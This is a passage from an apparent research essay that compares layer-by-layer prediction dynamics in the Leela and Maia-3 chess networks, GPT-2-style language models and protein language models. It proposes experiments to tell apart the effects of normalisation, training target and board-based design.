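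Leela's policy also depends on all 64 squares, while a language model's prediction comes from the vector at the last token. Sandmann and colleagues point out that this gives their lens access to every vector behind the final policy. In a language model, useful information may still be at earlier tokens, where the lens can't decode it. This difference should make language models look slower to settle than Leela, but the reported result is the opposite. However, a move's logit uses only two squares, so information about a later move can remain on a third square until an attention head transfers it.

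The training targets also differ, since Leela learns from search results and GPT-2 from observed text. If the search target makes Leela reorder moves in late layers, a chess network trained on human moves, such as Maia-3, should settle earlier. Maia-3's target is the one move a person played, just as a language model's is the one token a person wrote.

Litman found that the logit for a knight fork rose sharply at layer 5 in the smallest Maia-3, whose layers run from 0 to 7. A chess network can therefore change abruptly past its middle without being trained on search targets. But the experiment followed only one kind of move, so it doesn't show when the ranking of all moves settles.

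### Difficulty and playing strength

The tau comparison used ordinary game positions, so the difficulty of chess puzzles can't explain its result. But ordinary text may be easier than ordinary chess, since many tokens, especially function words, seem to settle early. Averaging over tokens that settle at many depths gives a smooth curve.

A fairer test would match tokens and chess positions by the entropy of the final output. If difficulty were the main cause, tau should then rise at similar depths in both domains. The available evidence is mostly against this explanation, since Csordás and colleagues found that language models didn't use their later layers more on harder problems.

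Measuring chess by playing strength and language by loss can also exaggerate the difference between the two, because a small improvement in move choice can raise the rating a lot. Leela's last layer adds almost 600 Elo points but lowers the average loss on hard puzzles by only 0.23 nats.

Long reasoning has a similar effect in language models. In Wang, Lyu and colleagues' experiments, removing a few layers from a reasoning model did little harm to one-letter answers but ruined long solutions. If researchers rated a language model's layers by how often each could finish such solutions, the late layers would probably look as decisive as Leela's. A fair comparison of chess and language would need either each layer's loss on Leela's training target or a language task where one error can spoil the whole result.

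### What chess and language share

Lad and colleagues divide language models into stages, and Sandmann and colleagues see a similar pattern in Leela. The resemblance is fairly loose, because Sandmann and colleagues identify Leela's phases mainly by playing strength, while Lad and colleagues use several other measurements.

Chess and language match more closely in the last feed-forward sublayer. Both groups measured the length of what feed-forward sublayers add to the stream and found a large increase near the output. The reasons may differ. In a Pre-LN model, a late layer has to outweigh a stream that has grown with depth, while in Leela it has to outweigh a stream that DeepNorm scales up. In both domains, the last layer can substantially change the answer, and researchers have found last feed-forward sublayers that lower the probability of a correct answer.

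### Proteins as a third domain

Protein language models can help separate some of these explanations. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models predict which amino acid belongs at a given place in the chain. They have about 20 options, not far from the number of legal moves in a chess position, but their architecture and training come from language models. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, some fill in hidden ones, and others generate proteins by diffusion.

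The researchers skipped one layer at a time at some positions in the chain and measured the effect on later layers at other positions. As in language models, skipping an early layer usually changed the later computation much more than skipping a late one. This happened with all three kinds of training, so the pattern doesn't depend on predicting the next token or on attending only to earlier tokens. In the models that attend in both directions, as Leela does, a second group of layers, near the input, also had little effect.

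Siji and colleagues then used a tuned lens to follow the predictions and found that the distribution moved towards the final one with depth. They conclude that the top choice is often fixed well before the last layer. This is evidence against the explanation that a small set of answers is enough to cause late reordering, because these models should then reorder late too.

The evidence has limits, however. In the larger versions of ESM2, a widely used family of protein models, agreement with the final top choice increased most in the last layers. With only 20 amino acids to choose from, a lens that defaults to a common one will also often match the final choice by chance. Unlike Leela's lens, this lens was trained to match the final output.

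ProteinGym contains 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. The researchers scored these mutations at every layer using each model's own output head, without a trained lens, and compared the scores with the measurements. In most of the larger models, the match improved mainly in the early and middle layers.

The exception was ESM3, whose performance was nearly flat over the first 60% of its layers and improved mainly after that. ESM3 learns from the structure and function of proteins as well as their sequences. In the first 60% of layers, its vectors for a protein's sequence closely resembled its vectors for the protein's structure. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly bring sequence and structure into a common form, and that later layers do most of the computation for the task. DPLM2, which also models both sequence and structure, didn't have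 this late rise, so combining the two isn't enough to cause it.

Measured in the same way, ESM3 improves at very different depths from the other protein models, even though they all perform the same task. A difference between one chess network and one family of language models could therefore easily have a cause other than chess.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The easiest useful experiment would compare GPT-1 with GPT-2 small. Both have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and both predict the next token, but GPT-1 uses Post-LN and GPT-2 uses Pre-LN. Researchers could apply Sandmann and colleagues' Post-LN lens to GPT-1 and measure tau. If GPT-1 also kept reordering its tokens until the late layers, normalisation would become a much more likely explanation for Leela's reordering. The two models were trained on different texts, so a pair trained on the same text would better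 isolate the effect of normalisation.

The chess side of the comparison needs a Pre-LN network, and Maia-3 might already be one. It uses Chessformer, the same general architecture as Leela's newer networks, but Monroe and colleagues' description doesn't specify where its main layers apply normalisation. The code and weights in CSSLab's public *Maia-3* repository should show this. Even if Maia-3 is Pre-LN, it would differ from Leela in both normalisation and training target.

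Training four small networks would separate those two causes. One pair would learn from search results and the other from human moves, with one Pre-LN and one Post-LN network in each pair. Monroe and colleagues trained 4-million-parameter networks on stored Leela games in about four days on one A100 GPU. Their human-move networks of similar size took about a week on two. At those rates, all four would need about 36 GPU-days. The results would point to different causes:

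| Networks that reorder their moves until late | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Only the two with Post-LN | Normalisation |
| Only the two trained on search results | The training target |
| Only the Post-LN network trained on search results | A combination of the two |
| All four | Chess, or the board-based design they share |
| None | Something else about Leela, such as its size |

Small networks may not reproduce everything that Leela does. The 4-million-parameter network solved 64% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 93.5% for the policy of the strongest Leela network that Monroe and colleagues tested. If none of the four networks reordered late, the next step would be to train larger ones.

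Researchers could also vary the target by using networks that learned from a conventional engine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters on positions labelled by Stockfish 16. The versions that Monroe and colleagues tested choose a move by estimating the value of each legal move, so ranking the moves at one layer would take a separate pass for each.

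Even if all four small networks reordered late, researchers would still have to separate the effect of chess from that of the board-based design. *UniMaia* (2026) notes that networks like Leela have knowledge of chess built into their board encoding and policy head, unlike models that treat chess as language. A language-style model that plays chess would not have this built-in knowledge.

General-purpose language models are a poor choice for this comparison because they rarely find the right move. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tested several on 200 endgame puzzles. Given a limited set of candidate moves, Llama 3.1 70B ranked the right one first in 28.5% of the puzzles and Qwen2.5 32B in 24.5%. The right move's log probability rose with depth in both models but stayed low. A move written as text can also span several tokens, so decoding one vector may give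 only its first part.

The surrounding text also affects Qwen's answers. In a test on 50 puzzles, Parfenova added an explanation written for a different puzzle, and the share of puzzles with the right move in Qwen's top three fell from 40% to 22%.

Allie, a chess model with 355 million parameters, would be more suitable. It reads a game as a sequence of moves and predicts the next one from 1,968 move tokens, attending only to earlier tokens. According to Monroe and colleagues, it predicts human moves with 55.7% accuracy without search, compared with 55.4% for the smallest Maia-3. The two models do the same task almost equally well, although Allie is designed like a language model and Maia-3 represents the board directly.

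If both models kept reordering their moves until the late layers, chess would be a more plausible cause, whereas the board-based design would be more plausible if only Maia-3 did so. *Decoding Chess Mastery* hints at the second result, since Davis and Sukthankar found that early layers of a chess-playing language model already identify moves that the final layer ranks highly.

Allie also has to infer the board from the list of moves, while Maia-3 receives it as input. Monroe and colleagues cite evidence that models like Allie reconstruct the board at each token. This reconstruction takes up some of the early layers and could delay Allie's move preferences for a reason unrelated to how it chooses between moves. Researchers could train probes to find the layer at which Allie has represented the whole board, then compare how the two models' move rankings change from that point on.
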